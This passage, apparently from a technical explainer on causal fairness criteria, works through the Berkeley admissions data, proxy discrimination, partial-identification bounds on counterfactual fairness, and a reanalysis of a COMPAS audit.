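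The ETT is much easier to identify than counterfactual fairness because it conditions only on the attribute. A person's attribute gives information about its own causes, such as neighbourhood or region, but not about how that person's mediators would respond to a change in the attribute. The calculation can therefore average over the mediators' distribution under a′, without the joint distribution that counterfactual fairness requires.

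In the teacher example, even testing counterfactual fairness does not require that joint distribution. Neighbourhood is not a descendant of the attribute, because the strength of a class does not affect where its school is. If neighbourhood is the only other feature on record, the auditor can therefore compute the contrast for each complete record. A weak class raises a teacher's risk of being fired by 18.25 points in a rich neighbourhood and lowers it by 1 point in a poor one. Counterfactual fairness requires both differences to be zero, so the auditor can show that the system fails it without using structural equations.

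### Berkeley admissions and adjustment for a mediator

In autumn 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants. The statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues found in 1975 that the difference largely vanished within departments. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most of their applicants. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reprints the counts for the six largest departments, which give these rates:

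| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Using department as C in the back-door formula gives admission rates of 43.0% for women and 38.7% for men, which turns women's 14-point disadvantage into a 4.3-point advantage. But this 4.3-point difference is not the total effect of sex on admission, because department is a mediator. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the data clearly show gender influencing the choice of department. About 51% of the men applied to departments A and B, compared with 7% of the women. The derivation of the back-door formula replaced P(c | do(a)) with P(c), and this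 step fails if sex (A) affects department (C).

If nothing confounds sex with admission, the total effect is the observed difference, 14 points against women. The adjusted figure measures a direct effect, the difference that would remain if department choices stayed fixed. This difference favours women by 0.1 points if everyone chooses departments as the women did and by 7.1 points if everyone chooses as the men did. Most of the gap between these two figures comes from department A, which favoured women by 20 points but received applications from only 108 of them.

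Makhlouf and colleagues list department both as a variable to adjust for and as a mediator. They find a raw admissions gap of −0.14 for women, but their estimates of the average treatment effect (another name for the total effect) are either zero or favour women. They take this as evidence that causal measures correct a misleading statistic. However, these estimates adjust for department, so they leave out the path through department choice. By their own definition, the total effect covers all causal paths, and without confounding it equals the raw gap. The data may well support the claim that admissions committees did not discriminate against women, but that claim concerns the direct effect.

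Which effect matters depends on the complaint. Plečko and Bareinboim expect that a university would be forbidden to use gender directly but might be allowed to use department choice. They connect the question to the American legal doctrines of disparate treatment, which concerns the use of the protected attribute itself, and disparate impact, which concerns unequal outcomes of a neutral rule. An employer can sometimes defend such a rule as a business necessity. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that gender norms and a scarcity of role models influence which departments applicants choose. A total effect of 14 points includes those influences, so it does not show that any committee was biased. Women may still have had unequal opportunities even if the direct effect is near zero.

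Even the direct effect is uncertain. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both department choice and admission, in which case comparing men and women within a department could mislead. This objection does not apply to the total effect, because a common cause of department choice and admission does not confound the effect of sex on either.

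Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested whether the records rule out a fair process if such a factor exists. If sex has no direct effect, two shares must add up to no more than 1 for each department. The first is the share of all men who both applied there and got in, or the same share for women if it is larger. The second is the corresponding larger share for people who applied there and were rejected.

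In their analysis, the inequality held in all one million draws from the plausible range of true frequencies. They conclude that direct discrimination is "undecidable" because models with and without it both fit the data. The largest sum, for department C, is only about 0.32. With applicants spread over six departments, the test could detect only extreme discrimination.

### Effects that cancel

The main objection to total effect and ETT is that they are averages, so opposite effects can cancel out. Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not be satisfied with guarantees that allow this.

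Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, give an example with two university departments. One admits only qualified men and the other only qualified women. Half of the applicants apply to each department, half are qualified, and gender, qualification and choice of department are independent of one another. If all applicants were men, the university would admit only the qualified applicants to the first department, a quarter of the total. If all were women, it would also admit a quarter. (The paper puts both rates at one half, but the argument only needs them to be equal.) The total effect is zero, and so is the ETT, because nothing confounds gender with admission. Yet a change of gender would reverse the decision for every qualified applicant.

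In the teacher example, a weak class hurts teachers in rich neighbourhoods and slightly helps those in poor ones. With the same firing rates, the total effect would be zero if only about 5.2% of schools were in rich neighbourhoods. In the Berkeley data, the direct effect of 0.1 points combines a 20-point advantage for women in department A with disadvantages of 3 and 4 points in departments C and E. Bhadane and colleagues warn that an average direct effect can hide such opposite biases.

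An auditor can often detect such cancellation by computing the effect separately for people with different recorded features. In the two-department example, men applying to the first department have a 50% chance of admission and women have none. Because gender does not affect department or qualifications in this example, that difference is a causal effect. The breakdown requires more care if the feature is a mediator, as department was at Berkeley.

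Salimi and colleagues propose a stricter criterion, under which the protected attribute must make no difference to the outcome when the other recorded variables are also set by intervention, whatever combination of values they are given. The two-department example rightly fails this test. But Salimi and colleagues concede that a process can pass it and still be unfair to individuals if an unrecorded factor decides who benefits, as the coin toss did in the second interview model.

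Counterfactual fairness can miss such a factor too, as in the example of the loan officer who relied on interviews. It is more sensitive than the ETT only to the extent that the record helps distinguish people who gain from those who lose.

### The case for measuring groups

Salimi and colleagues defend population measures because they can be tested with data, unlike individual counterfactuals. A nonzero total effect also proves that the attribute changes at least one person's prediction, which may be all a regulator needs to show that a system discriminates.

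An effect of zero for the whole population is only weak evidence that a system is fair. Zero effects within many groups defined by non-descendants of the protected attribute are better evidence, although opposite effects that depend on an unrecorded factor could still cancel out within each group.

Makhlouf and colleagues doubt that the ETT suits fairness. They argue that in medicine, a patient who endured a painful treatment may wonder whether it was worthwhile, while nobody is interested in the effect of treating someone who did not need it. In fairness, bias can run in either direction, so they see less reason to single out one group. But an auditor can calculate the ETT for each group, and a complaint usually comes from people who have the attribute in question.

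This distinction matters for compensation. In the teacher data, the system fires 29 of the 500 teachers with weak classes. According to the ETT, about 14 of those firings are due to the weak classes. Multiplying the total effect by 500 would attribute 43 firings to weak classes, more than the 29 that occurred. The total effect is larger because it averages over all teachers, half of whom have strong classes. The system would treat those teachers harshly if they had weak classes, but it has not harmed them in this way.

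## No proxy discrimination

Total effect and the effect of treatment on the treated both depend on changing people's race, sex or religion, which nobody can do. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) propose changing a proxy instead. A predictor can pick up a person's race or sex from proxies such as their name, their appearance or the language they speak at home, and experimenters can change some of these. Their criterion, no proxy discrimination, requires that an intervention on the proxy leave the distribution of predictions unchanged.

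### The dispute over interventions on race and sex

Kilbertus and colleagues object that an intervention on race or gender is hard to conceive, especially for one person, and that no randomised trial could carry it out. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) gives the example of a pregnant woman whose job application is rejected. Asking what would have happened if she were a man could mean imagining someone born male or someone the employer believed was a man, and it is unclear whether this man is pregnant. If he was born male, the comparison may be between two people with very different lives, which undermines the reason for using a counterfactual.

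Standard causal methods also assume that a treatment has only one version. Makhlouf and colleagues think fairness problems typically meet this assumption, because an attribute such as gender is intrinsic to the person. The pregnant applicant is a counterexample, since being born male and passing for male at an interview could lead to different decisions.

Kusner and colleagues reply that it is "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an idealised intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could perform them all together. For example, researchers who randomise the names on job applications are intervening on "race perception". Kusner and colleagues add that people can call unfairness real only because there are plausible causal chains from race to decisions.

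Under this reply, do(A=a) has a meaning only once somebody has decided which specific interventions it covers. The answer will differ depending on whether those interventions include upbringing and schooling or only the name on the form. The two positions are therefore closer than they look. Kilbertus presents proxies as a way to describe a range of interventions, some easier to imagine and perform than others, and Kusner and colleagues also list a change of name.

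Name experiments find discrimination. Kilbertus cites one from 2004 in which applications with typically white names received considerably more callbacks than those with typically African-American names. Such an experiment measures how recruiters react to a name, but not any discrimination that applicants experienced before they applied.

### Two definitions

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a descendant of the protected attribute that "we choose to label as a proxy". They have in mind a clearly defined, observable quantity that correlates strongly with the attribute and should not affect the prediction. In a hiring example from Makhlouf and colleagues, the employer may consider a candidate's education, but a mechanical hobby is a proxy because it usually reveals gender.

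Potential proxy discrimination depends only on the causal graph. A variable exhibits it if a directed path from the protected attribute to the variable passes through a proxy and the variable is not itself a proxy. The proxy may then influence the prediction, but its effects along different paths can cancel out.

Proxy discrimination depends on the predictions themselves. A predictor is free of it if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

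P(Ŷ | do(P=p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P=p′)).

(P denotes a probability before a bracket and the proxy elsewhere in this section.) This is the total-effect criterion with the proxy in place of the protected attribute.

Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate the definition with a hiring graph. They call it free of proxy discrimination because an intervention has removed the arrow from gender to hobby, but every intervention on hobby removes that arrow. Proxy discrimination depends on whether the decision still changes with the hobby, which it may do as long as an arrow leads from hobby to decision.

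### Removing the influence of a name

Suppose a bank predicts how risky each loan applicant is. Half of the applicants belong to a religious minority (A = 1) and half do not (A = −1). P measures how typical an applicant's name is of the minority, and X is a risk rating from an outside agency:

P ← A + N_P

X ← 2A + 0.5P + N_X

Ŷ ← λ_P P + λ_X X

The name raises the rating because the agency's staff react to it. Belonging to the minority also raises the rating in other ways, for example through lower wages. N_P and N_X cover all other influences. They are independent of A and of each other, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The bank chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X.

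Kilbertus and colleagues remove proxy discrimination in four steps:

1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its equation with P = p.
2. Substitute the other equations into the predictor until only p and variables without causes remain: Ŷ = (λ_P + 0.5λ_X)p + λ_X(2A + N_X).
3. Require the distribution of Ŷ to be the same for every p. The intervention does not change A or N_X, so the coefficient of p must be zero, which gives λ_P = −0.5λ_X.
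4. Fit the remaining weight to the training data. The predictor is now Ŷ = λ_X(X − 0.5P).

The corrected predictor subtracts the part of the rating due to the name. With λ_X = 1, an applicant with P = 2 and X = 5 gets a prediction of 4. If the same applicant had a neutral name, with P = 0, the agency would have rated them 4 and the prediction would still have been 4.

Omitting the name from the inputs would not be enough here. The name affects the rating, so the predictor Ŷ = X would still rise by 0.5 for each unit of P. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that omission is enough if no directed path leads from the proxy to any feature that the predictor uses. For example, if the agency's staff never saw names, the rating would be X = 2A + N_X. It would still correlate with names, since religion affects both, but changing a name would not change it.

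The procedure can also work for non-linear models, provided that the predictor can use the proxy directly to cancel the proxy's effect on the features. Kilbertus gives the example of a proxy that multiplies the whole expression by a nonzero factor, which the predictor can divide out. If the proxy instead enters through a function such as sin(e^(X·P)), it is unclear how the predictor could cancel its effect.

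### Unresolved discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues call no proxy discrimination the benevolent viewpoint, because it permits any influence of the protected attribute that does not pass through a proxy. The sceptical viewpoint forbids every influence unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is a variable that the attribute affects in a way people accept as legitimate. For example, an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin may still require language skills, which often depend on it. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if a directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

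If P in the equations above were a resolving variable, the developer would want to keep the term 0.5P and cancel 2A. This would require adding A to the inputs with a weight of −2λ_X. Without access to A, the developer would have to set λ_X to zero, which would also remove the legitimate part of X. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that it is generally impossible to tell from the data alone whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even if that predictor is the most accurate one possible.

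### Estimating the effect of the proxy

The bank does not know that the name's coefficient is 0.5 and has to estimate it. Regressing ratings on names alone gives a slope of

Cov(X, P) / Var(P) = (2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 1.5.

The slope is too large because minority names are more common among people whose ratings are higher for other reasons. The bank would then use X − 1.5P, which falls by 1 for each unit of P. That effect is twice as large as the one the bank wanted to remove, and in the opposite direction. Regressing ratings on names and religion together gives the correct slopes, 0.5 for names and 2 for religion.

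Kilbertus and colleagues express this as the difference between E[X | P] and E[X | do(P)]. In this graph the two are equal only if religion does not affect names, or affects ratings only through names. They warn that subtracting E[X | P] to make features "fair", though tempting, confuses removing the effect of a proxy with removing the effect of the attribute.

Religion is a confounder of names and ratings here, so the bank can adjust for it with the back-door formula. The bank therefore needs records of applicants' religion to build the predictor, although the finished predictor does not use them. This requirement is in tension with one argument for proxies, that measurements of the protected attribute are often imperfect. If the bank's measure of religion had an independent error with a variance of 1, adjusting for that measure would give a slope of about 1.17 instead of 0.5.

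Parents' education might be another confounder, influencing both the names they choose and their children's later finances. If this gave N_P and N_X a covariance of 0.3, the slope after adjusting for religion would be 0.8. To correct for this, the bank would have to record parental education or find an instrumental variable, which affects names and affects ratings only through names.

To test a predictor against this criterion, an auditor needs only a correct graph of the variables around the proxy and measurements of enough confounders to identify P(Ŷ | do(P=p)). The test does not require the value of N_X for any individual, or any assumption about how a person's features under one name relate to the same person's features under another. Correcting the predictor by subtraction also requires assuming that each unit of the proxy adds a fixed amount to the feature.

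An experiment can replace some of these assumptions, but not always all. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an intervention on a proxy as "conceptually easier to parse" than one on the protected attribute. Such an intervention may still be hard to perform. If an auditor sends the bank applications with random names, the experiment measures only λ_P, because the agency's ratings are already on file and do not change. To include the effect of names on ratings, the auditor would have to randomise names before the agency assigns the ratings. For features that develop over a lifetime, such as school grades, that could mean changing a child's name.

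### Averages and fixed features

Kilbertus and colleagues define a weaker version of the criterion that requires only the mean prediction to stay the same. Suppose half of the agency's staff ignore names and the other half add a full point to the rating for each unit of P. The average effect is still 0.5, and the bank uses X − 0.5P. When an intervention raises P from 0 to 1, half of the predictions rise by 0.5 and half fall by 0.5. The predictor meets the weaker criterion because the mean does not change, but it fails the original criterion because the predictions become more spread out.

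The main criterion can also miss opposite effects that cancel out. In the second interview model from the section on identification, one interviewer passed only members of a religious minority and the other passed only non-members. Suppose they instead judged applicants by two kinds of names, with each interviewer passing only one kind. The pass rate would be one half for either kind of name, so the process would show no proxy discrimination even though every applicant's result depended on their name.

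A third version, which Kilbertus and colleagues call individual proxy discrimination, compares predictions under different values of the proxy among people with the same features:

P(Ŷ | do(P=p), X=x) = P(Ŷ | do(P=p′), X=x).

Despite its name, this version compares different people who share the same features, as Kilbertus and colleagues note. For software that reads only P and X, it simply requires the software to ignore P, because P and X together fix the prediction. It therefore reverses the verdict on the bank's first two predictors, shown here with λ_X = 1:

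| Predictor | Change per unit of P, rating held fixed | Change per unit of P, rating recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.5 |
| X − 0.5P | −0.5 | 0 |
| X − 1.5P | −1.5 | −1 |

A regulator who checks whether the software reads names would approve the first predictor and reject the second. The criterion of no proxy discrimination gives the opposite result because it depends on the name's influence on the rating.

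Whether this influence should count depends on how it arises. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes software that selects applicants for a programming job. It gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to an applicant's university subject. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so their subject increases their experience. If someone labels the subject as a proxy for gender, the software exhibits proxy discrimination because the subject affects selection through experience, even though the software hardly uses the subject directly.

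To correct this, the developer would have to subtract the experience that applicants gained because of their subject. A software engineering graduate would then need more experience than a history graduate to get the same score. Subtraction makes sense for the bank, whose ratings reflect the prejudice of the agency's staff, but less sense for experience that makes someone a better programmer. The criterion treats both cases alike, so anyone who labels a variable a proxy must also object to everything it causes.

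### Influences that bypass the proxy

The equation that defines proxy discrimination does not include the protected attribute. In the bank example, the corrected prediction is 2A + N_X, which still depends on religion. It averages 2 for members of the minority and −2 for everyone else. The correction reduces the gap between the groups only from 5 points to 4, because most of the effect of religion does not pass through names.

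A bank could refuse every applicant who stated on the form that they belonged to the minority. If it ignored names, no intervention on names would change its decisions, so the decisions would show no proxy discrimination. This criterion is therefore not enough on its own to establish fairness. Kilbertus and colleagues do not let the predictor read A in their main example, and they say that they are not committing to a single fairness criterion.

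The choice of labels creates a similar gap. A lender that has labelled only names as proxies can still use neighbourhood, first language or the school an applicant attended. If no variable is labelled a proxy, every predictor passes. Kilbertus leaves the choice to modellers and other stakeholders and regards this deliberate judgement as central to the proposal. Labelling makes the judgement visible, but a company that labels its own variables has an incentive to label few of them as proxies.

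Even an honest labeller can overlook a proxy that consists of several features. Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that the language people speak at home is much better evidence of whether they are immigrants when we also know which country they live in. The definition allows P to stand for several variables at once, so a developer can label such a combination if somebody notices it.

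Tschantz also questions the requirement that a proxy be a descendant of the protected attribute. An employer who wants to avoid workers with expensive health problems might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low health costs, but neither causes the other.

The requirement also excludes region in the first section's bank example, because region affects religion there and not the reverse. Yet redlining, the refusal of services to neighbourhoods because of their racial or ethnic composition, is perhaps the best-known historical example of proxy discrimination. An auditor can avoid this problem by dropping the requirement, since the equation works for any variable on which an intervention makes sense.

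### Rival meanings of "proxy"

Tschantz finds that authors mean different things by proxy discrimination and breaks their definitions into elements. The most basic is capacity, meaning how well the proxy reveals the protected attribute. Another is use, meaning that the proxy influences the prediction. Some authors also require that the predictor not use the attribute itself, or that the final decisions differ between groups. The strictest definitions require that the predictor use the proxy because the proxy reveals the attribute, or because the predictor has no access to the attribute.

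Many variables can reveal a protected attribute, so this capacity proves little by itself. Software could probably infer skin colour from photographs of faces, but Weerts and colleagues note that this does not mean every program trained on the photographs uses that information against anyone. A definition of proxy discrimination that requires both capacity and use can still be too broad. Tschantz describes a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which is more common in some racial groups. A doctor who uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia relies on a variable that correlates with race, but it would be odd to call this racial discrimination by proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues can avoid this result because their definition does not require anyone to label the allele as a proxy. For the same reason, their definition cannot explain why the allele is acceptable and a name is not.

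The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a feature that predicts the outcome because of its link to the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that uses membership of a patient support group to predict health costs, because members are likely to carry the gene for Huntington's disease. They contrast it with an employer who judges applicants' qualifications by the vocabulary in their letters. Suppose that education enlarges people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. Vocabulary then correlates with religion, but it predicts qualifications because of education, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination.

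Some auditors test for such substitution by training a model with and without the protected attribute. If a feature's weight shrinks when the attribute is included, they conclude that the feature was standing in for it. Tschantz shows that the result can depend on the training method. When two features carry the same information, ridge regression, which discourages large weights, can give each of them half the weight, so each would look like a proxy for the other.

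Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. A definition precise enough to enforce would be either artificially narrow or so broad that it ruled out almost all classification. This is a fair reason not to treat P(Ŷ | do(P=p)) as the meaning of proxy discrimination, but it is a weaker objection to using the equation for a narrower purpose, such as checking whether applicants' names affect loan decisions.

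### Proxies in law

In European Union law, the definition of a proxy can determine whether a company may defend its system. A company can justify indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group, if it has a proportionate reason. Direct discrimination generally has no such defence. Weerts and colleagues argue that software can discriminate directly if it uses a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic and treats someone less favourably as a result. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that pregnancy is linked to sex in this way. Under this reasoning, rejecting an applicant because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, and a court need not consider how she would have been treated if she were a man.

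An inextricable link is a much stronger condition than being a descendant. A name that only makes it more likely that someone belongs to a minority may well not meet it, so a predictor could show proxy discrimination in the causal sense without committing direct discrimination in the legal sense. Weerts and colleagues also warn that a model that passes their test may still be unlawful, since courts recognise other forms of direct discrimination.

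American law is more permissive about proxies. Weerts and colleagues explain that disparate treatment requires intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic, so most scholars have assumed that a company can avoid it by leaving that characteristic out of the model. According to Tschantz, several scholars expect predictive models to qualify easily for the business-necessity defence against disparate impact, because their features correlate with job performance almost by construction. Others would require the employer to explain why its model does not merely use some features as a proxy for race.

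*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) examines the legal position since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. It argues that a ban on proxies makes little sense in most cases, because society gains more when the law weighs an institution's legitimate aims against the harm of indirect discrimination and the expense of finding a fairer method. The no proxy discrimination criterion does not allow this weighing, because it requires the proxy's effect to be exactly zero.

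The same paper discusses a college whose admissions model uses applicants' high school in place of their race 20% of the time. This alone would not prove intent, but intentional discrimination would become more plausible if the college knew about it and kept using the model. Legal scholars whom Tschantz cites warn that making liability depend on knowledge would discourage employers from looking closely at their own models.

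## Bounds on counterfactual fairness when it cannot be identified

Many causal models can fit the same data, but an auditor can calculate the smallest and largest effects they allow. Statisticians call this partial identification. The range between these bounds may be narrow enough to show that a predictor is unfair, or so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

### Pass rates of 50% and 70%

In the interview example, both religious groups passed at the same rate. Suppose instead that 70% of the minority (A = 1) pass and 50% of everyone else (A = 0), that nothing confounds religion with the result X, and that Ŷ = X as before. Let t be the share of applicants who would pass whatever their religion. The pass rates then fix the other shares:

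| Kind of applicant | Share |
|---|---|
| Passes either way | t |
| Passes only if A = 0 | 0.5 − t |
| Passes only if A = 1 | 0.7 − t |
| Fails either way | t − 0.2 |

No share can be negative, so t lies between 0.2 and 0.5.

Half of the applicants with A = 0 passed. Someone in this half would also have passed as a member of the minority with probability t/0.5, which is between 0.4 and 1. Someone with A = 0 who failed would have passed as a member with probability (0.7 − t)/0.5, which has the same range but falls as t rises. If t = 0.5, everyone who passed would still pass, along with 40% of those who failed. If t = 0.2, only 40% of those who passed would still pass, along with everyone who failed. For every value of t, 70% would pass as members, so the average effect is 0.2.

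These records prove that the predictor is unfair, because at least 40% of the non-members who failed would have passed as members. The share of all applicants whose result depends on their religion is 1.2 − 2t, which could be anywhere from 20% to 80% given these records.

Monotonicity here means that nobody would pass as a non-member but fail as a member. Under this assumption, t is 0.5, and the probability is 1 for non-members who passed and 0.4 for those who failed. Every other value of t fits the records equally well.

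The bounds are also valid only if there is no confounding. If religion and interview results might share a hidden cause, we cannot use the pass rate among members to infer how non-members would have done as members, and both ranges widen to 0 to 1.

Other recorded features can narrow the bounds, as *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) explains. Suppose that half of each religious group is young, and that the pass rates differ by age:

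| | Pass rate, A = 0 | Pass rate, A = 1 | Non-member who passed would still pass | Non-member who failed would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 50% | 0 to 1 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| Older | 80% | 90% | 0.875 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Everyone, using age | 50% | 70% | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Everyone, ignoring age | 50% | 70% | 0.4 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |

Using age tightens the bounds for the average non-member. But counterfactual fairness conditions on the whole record, including age, so the auditor needs the rows for each age. For a young non-member who passed, the bounds are now as wide as possible.

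### Response types and linear programming

*PC-Fairness* extends this calculation to larger graphs and to effects along chosen causal paths. Its authors, Yongkai Wu and colleagues, define the path-specific counterfactual effect as

PCE_π(a′, a | o) = P(Ŷ_{a′|π, a|π̄} = y | o) − P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | o).

Here π is a set of causal paths and o is what the auditor knows about a person or group. In the first term, the attribute has the value a′ along the paths in π and the value a along all other paths, π̄. When π contains every path, the expression is the total effect if o is empty, and the quantity that counterfactual fairness requires to be zero if o is a person's full record. An auditor can also combine a full record with selected indirect paths to check whether one individual suffered indirect discrimination.

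The four kinds of applicant in the interview example are response types, which are complete rules for how a variable responds to its parents. A two-valued variable with one two-valued parent has four response types. With two such parents it has 16, with three it has 256, and with five it has more than four billion. A person's latent variables, however complicated, only determine which response type the person has for each observed variable. An unknown causal model can therefore be described by the share of people with each combination of response types.

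A computer then finds the smallest and largest values of PCE_π for which the shares reproduce the distribution of the records, add up to 1, and are not negative. Both the effect and these conditions are sums of shares, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The bounds are the tightest possible because the search covers every model that fits. If the auditor assumes that some variables have no hidden common cause, their response types are independent and the conditions may contain products of unknown shares, which can make the problem much harder.

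Wu and colleagues set a tolerance τ of 0.1. They call a predictor fair if the whole interval lies between −τ and τ, unfair if the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ, and undetermined otherwise.

In simulated data with a hidden common cause, the true effect fell within the bounds for all four profiles tested, but each interval was exactly 1 wide. One ran from −0.4548 to 0.5452. An auditor who knew the actual rate of the prediction (0.4548) but nothing about the counterfactual rate would get the same interval.

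The method did much better in simulated data with no hidden common causes. For one path-specific effect, an older method gave a range of −0.261 to 0.266. The linear programme gave a range of 0.177 to 0.184, which contains the true value of 0.179 and shows that the predictor is unfair. For one profile, the range of the counterfactual effect shrank from [−0.438, −0.021] to [−0.078, −0.021]. The new range is within the tolerance.

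The gain was smaller on the Adult census data. With the new bounds, the same rule classifies the predictions as unfair for four of eight profiles of age, education and marital status, fair for one and undetermined for three. With the older bounds, it gives the same result for seven of the eight.

In *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) need only the order of causes that the question implies, not a causal graph. For example, sex comes before choice of department, which comes before admission. They also merge combinations of response types that produce the same record and the same answer, which reduces 294,912 combinations to 60 for the Berkeley admissions data.

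The bounds for the direct effect of being female on admission at Berkeley are −0.691 to 0.688. The usual assumptions, which exclude hidden confounding, give a single value of 0.043. Assuming only that sex is unconfounded still leaves a range of −0.503 to 0.497. Most of the apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that no hidden factor affects both department choice and admission, which Kruskal questioned.

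### Sampling the models that fit

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim generate many models that fit the data and compute the fairness measure in each. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm first finds causal graphs compatible with the records, and the auditor removes those that conflict with background knowledge. For each remaining graph, the method replaces every hidden cause with a variable that has a finite number of states. The authors prove that the resulting models can still reproduce the same distributions of records and values of the fairness measure. For example, if hidden causes link four two-valued variables, 16 states are enough to reproduce any distribution of records, and 17 are enough to reproduce the fairness measure as well.

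The method then repeats four steps:

1. Give each person a latent state at random, choosing only among states that could have produced their record and favouring the more probable ones.
2. Build new structural equations at random that turn each person's state into that person's record.
3. Count the people in each state, and draw new probabilities for the states based on the counts.
4. Compute the fairness measure in the resulting model.

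This is a form of Gibbs sampling, which draws samples from a complicated distribution by updating one part of the sample at a time. The auditor discards the early rounds and reports the range of the middle 95% of the remaining results.

Such a range can exclude values that fit the data, so it is not a worst-case bound. Suppose a sampler treated every value of t between 0.2 and 0.5 as equally likely in the interview example. For non-members who passed, it would give a range of 0.415 to 0.985 for the probability that they would still have passed. This range excludes 1, the value that monotonicity implies, even though 1 fits the records perfectly, and no amount of extra data would bring 1 into the range. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

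They tested the method on 50,000 simulated people with four binary variables. The true model had no hidden common causes, but the sampler allowed for two because the data and background knowledge could not exclude them. The 95% intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects.

### The spurious effect and the COMPAS audit

The spurious effect is the difference that would remain between two groups if both had the same value of the protected attribute:

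SE_{a,a′}(y) = P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a′) − P(Ŷ = y | A = a).

For the mean scores at the bank in the first section, the part of the gap due to region is 51 − 63 = −12 points.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as the observed gap minus the total effect. This also gives −12 for the bank, but the two definitions differ in the teacher example, where the observed gap is zero. There, the formula above gives −2.85 percentage points and the subtraction gives −8.625, because the total effect averages over all teachers.

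Rho and colleagues used the formula above to audit COMPAS, a score from 1 to 10 that American courts have used to predict reoffending. They used scores from Broward County, Florida, that ProPublica had published in 2016. They reduced every variable to two values. A score above 5 counts as high, race is African-American or other, and age is over or under 30. The remaining variables are sex, whether the current charge is a felony, and whether the defendant has more than two prior offences.

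The audit splits each observed gap in the rate of high scores into three parts. The direct effect bypasses the recorded charge and prior offences, and the indirect effect passes through them. The gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect, minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The table gives the 95% intervals:

| Change | Observed gap | Direct effect of the reverse change | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
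|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other race to African-American | 0.254 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 to 0.277 |
| Under 30 to over 30 | −0.202 | 0.033 to 0.451 | −0.111 to −0.035 | −0.261 to 0.316 |
| Female to male | 0.063 | 0 | −0.020 to 0.166 | −0.128 to 0.152 |

The zeros are assumptions. The graph for race contains no causal path from race to the score, so Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. They attribute the whole racial gap to hidden common causes, such as where people live.

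The results for age are hard to reconcile. The paper reports a negative direct effect of being over 30, but the interval it cites, −0.235 to 0.001, includes zero. Another estimate of the direct path lies mostly above zero, at −0.004 to 0.098. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, the paper finds that being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by 3 to 37 points with a misdemeanour charge and 1 to 25 points with a felony charge. For those with fewer prior offences, the sampler did not converge.

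The direction of the effect of sex depends on a woman's record, which an average over all women would hide. A woman with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences would have been 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score as a man. A woman with a felony charge and more than two prior offences would have been 2 to 41 percentage points less likely to get one as a man.

### How much the race result depends on the graph

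If race cannot affect the score, the spurious effect equals the observed gap of 0.254. The width of the interval around it reflects sampling variation, not uncertainty about the causes. The audit states that a person of another race would have been about 23% to 27% more likely to get a high score if they had been African-American, "solely through the spurious paths". But the spurious effect compares different people, and under the audit's own graph that person's score would have stayed the same.

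Suppose instead that race affects the number of prior offences on a person's record, that this number affects the score, and that nothing confounds race with either. Then the same 0.254 is a total effect and the spurious effect is zero. Rho and colleagues describe this path when they introduce their method, noting that a racially biased judge may be stricter about the same behaviour, but they omit it from their COMPAS graph for race.

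Most other analyses of the data include such a path:

- *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), by Nabi and Shpitser, allows race to influence prior convictions, and concludes that the company's model is probably severely discriminatory even without race as an input.
- *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), which Bareinboim also co-wrote, finds nonzero direct and indirect effects of race on the predictions of Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS.
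- *Technical Report* (2026) draws arrows from race, sex and age to both prior offences and the current charge.
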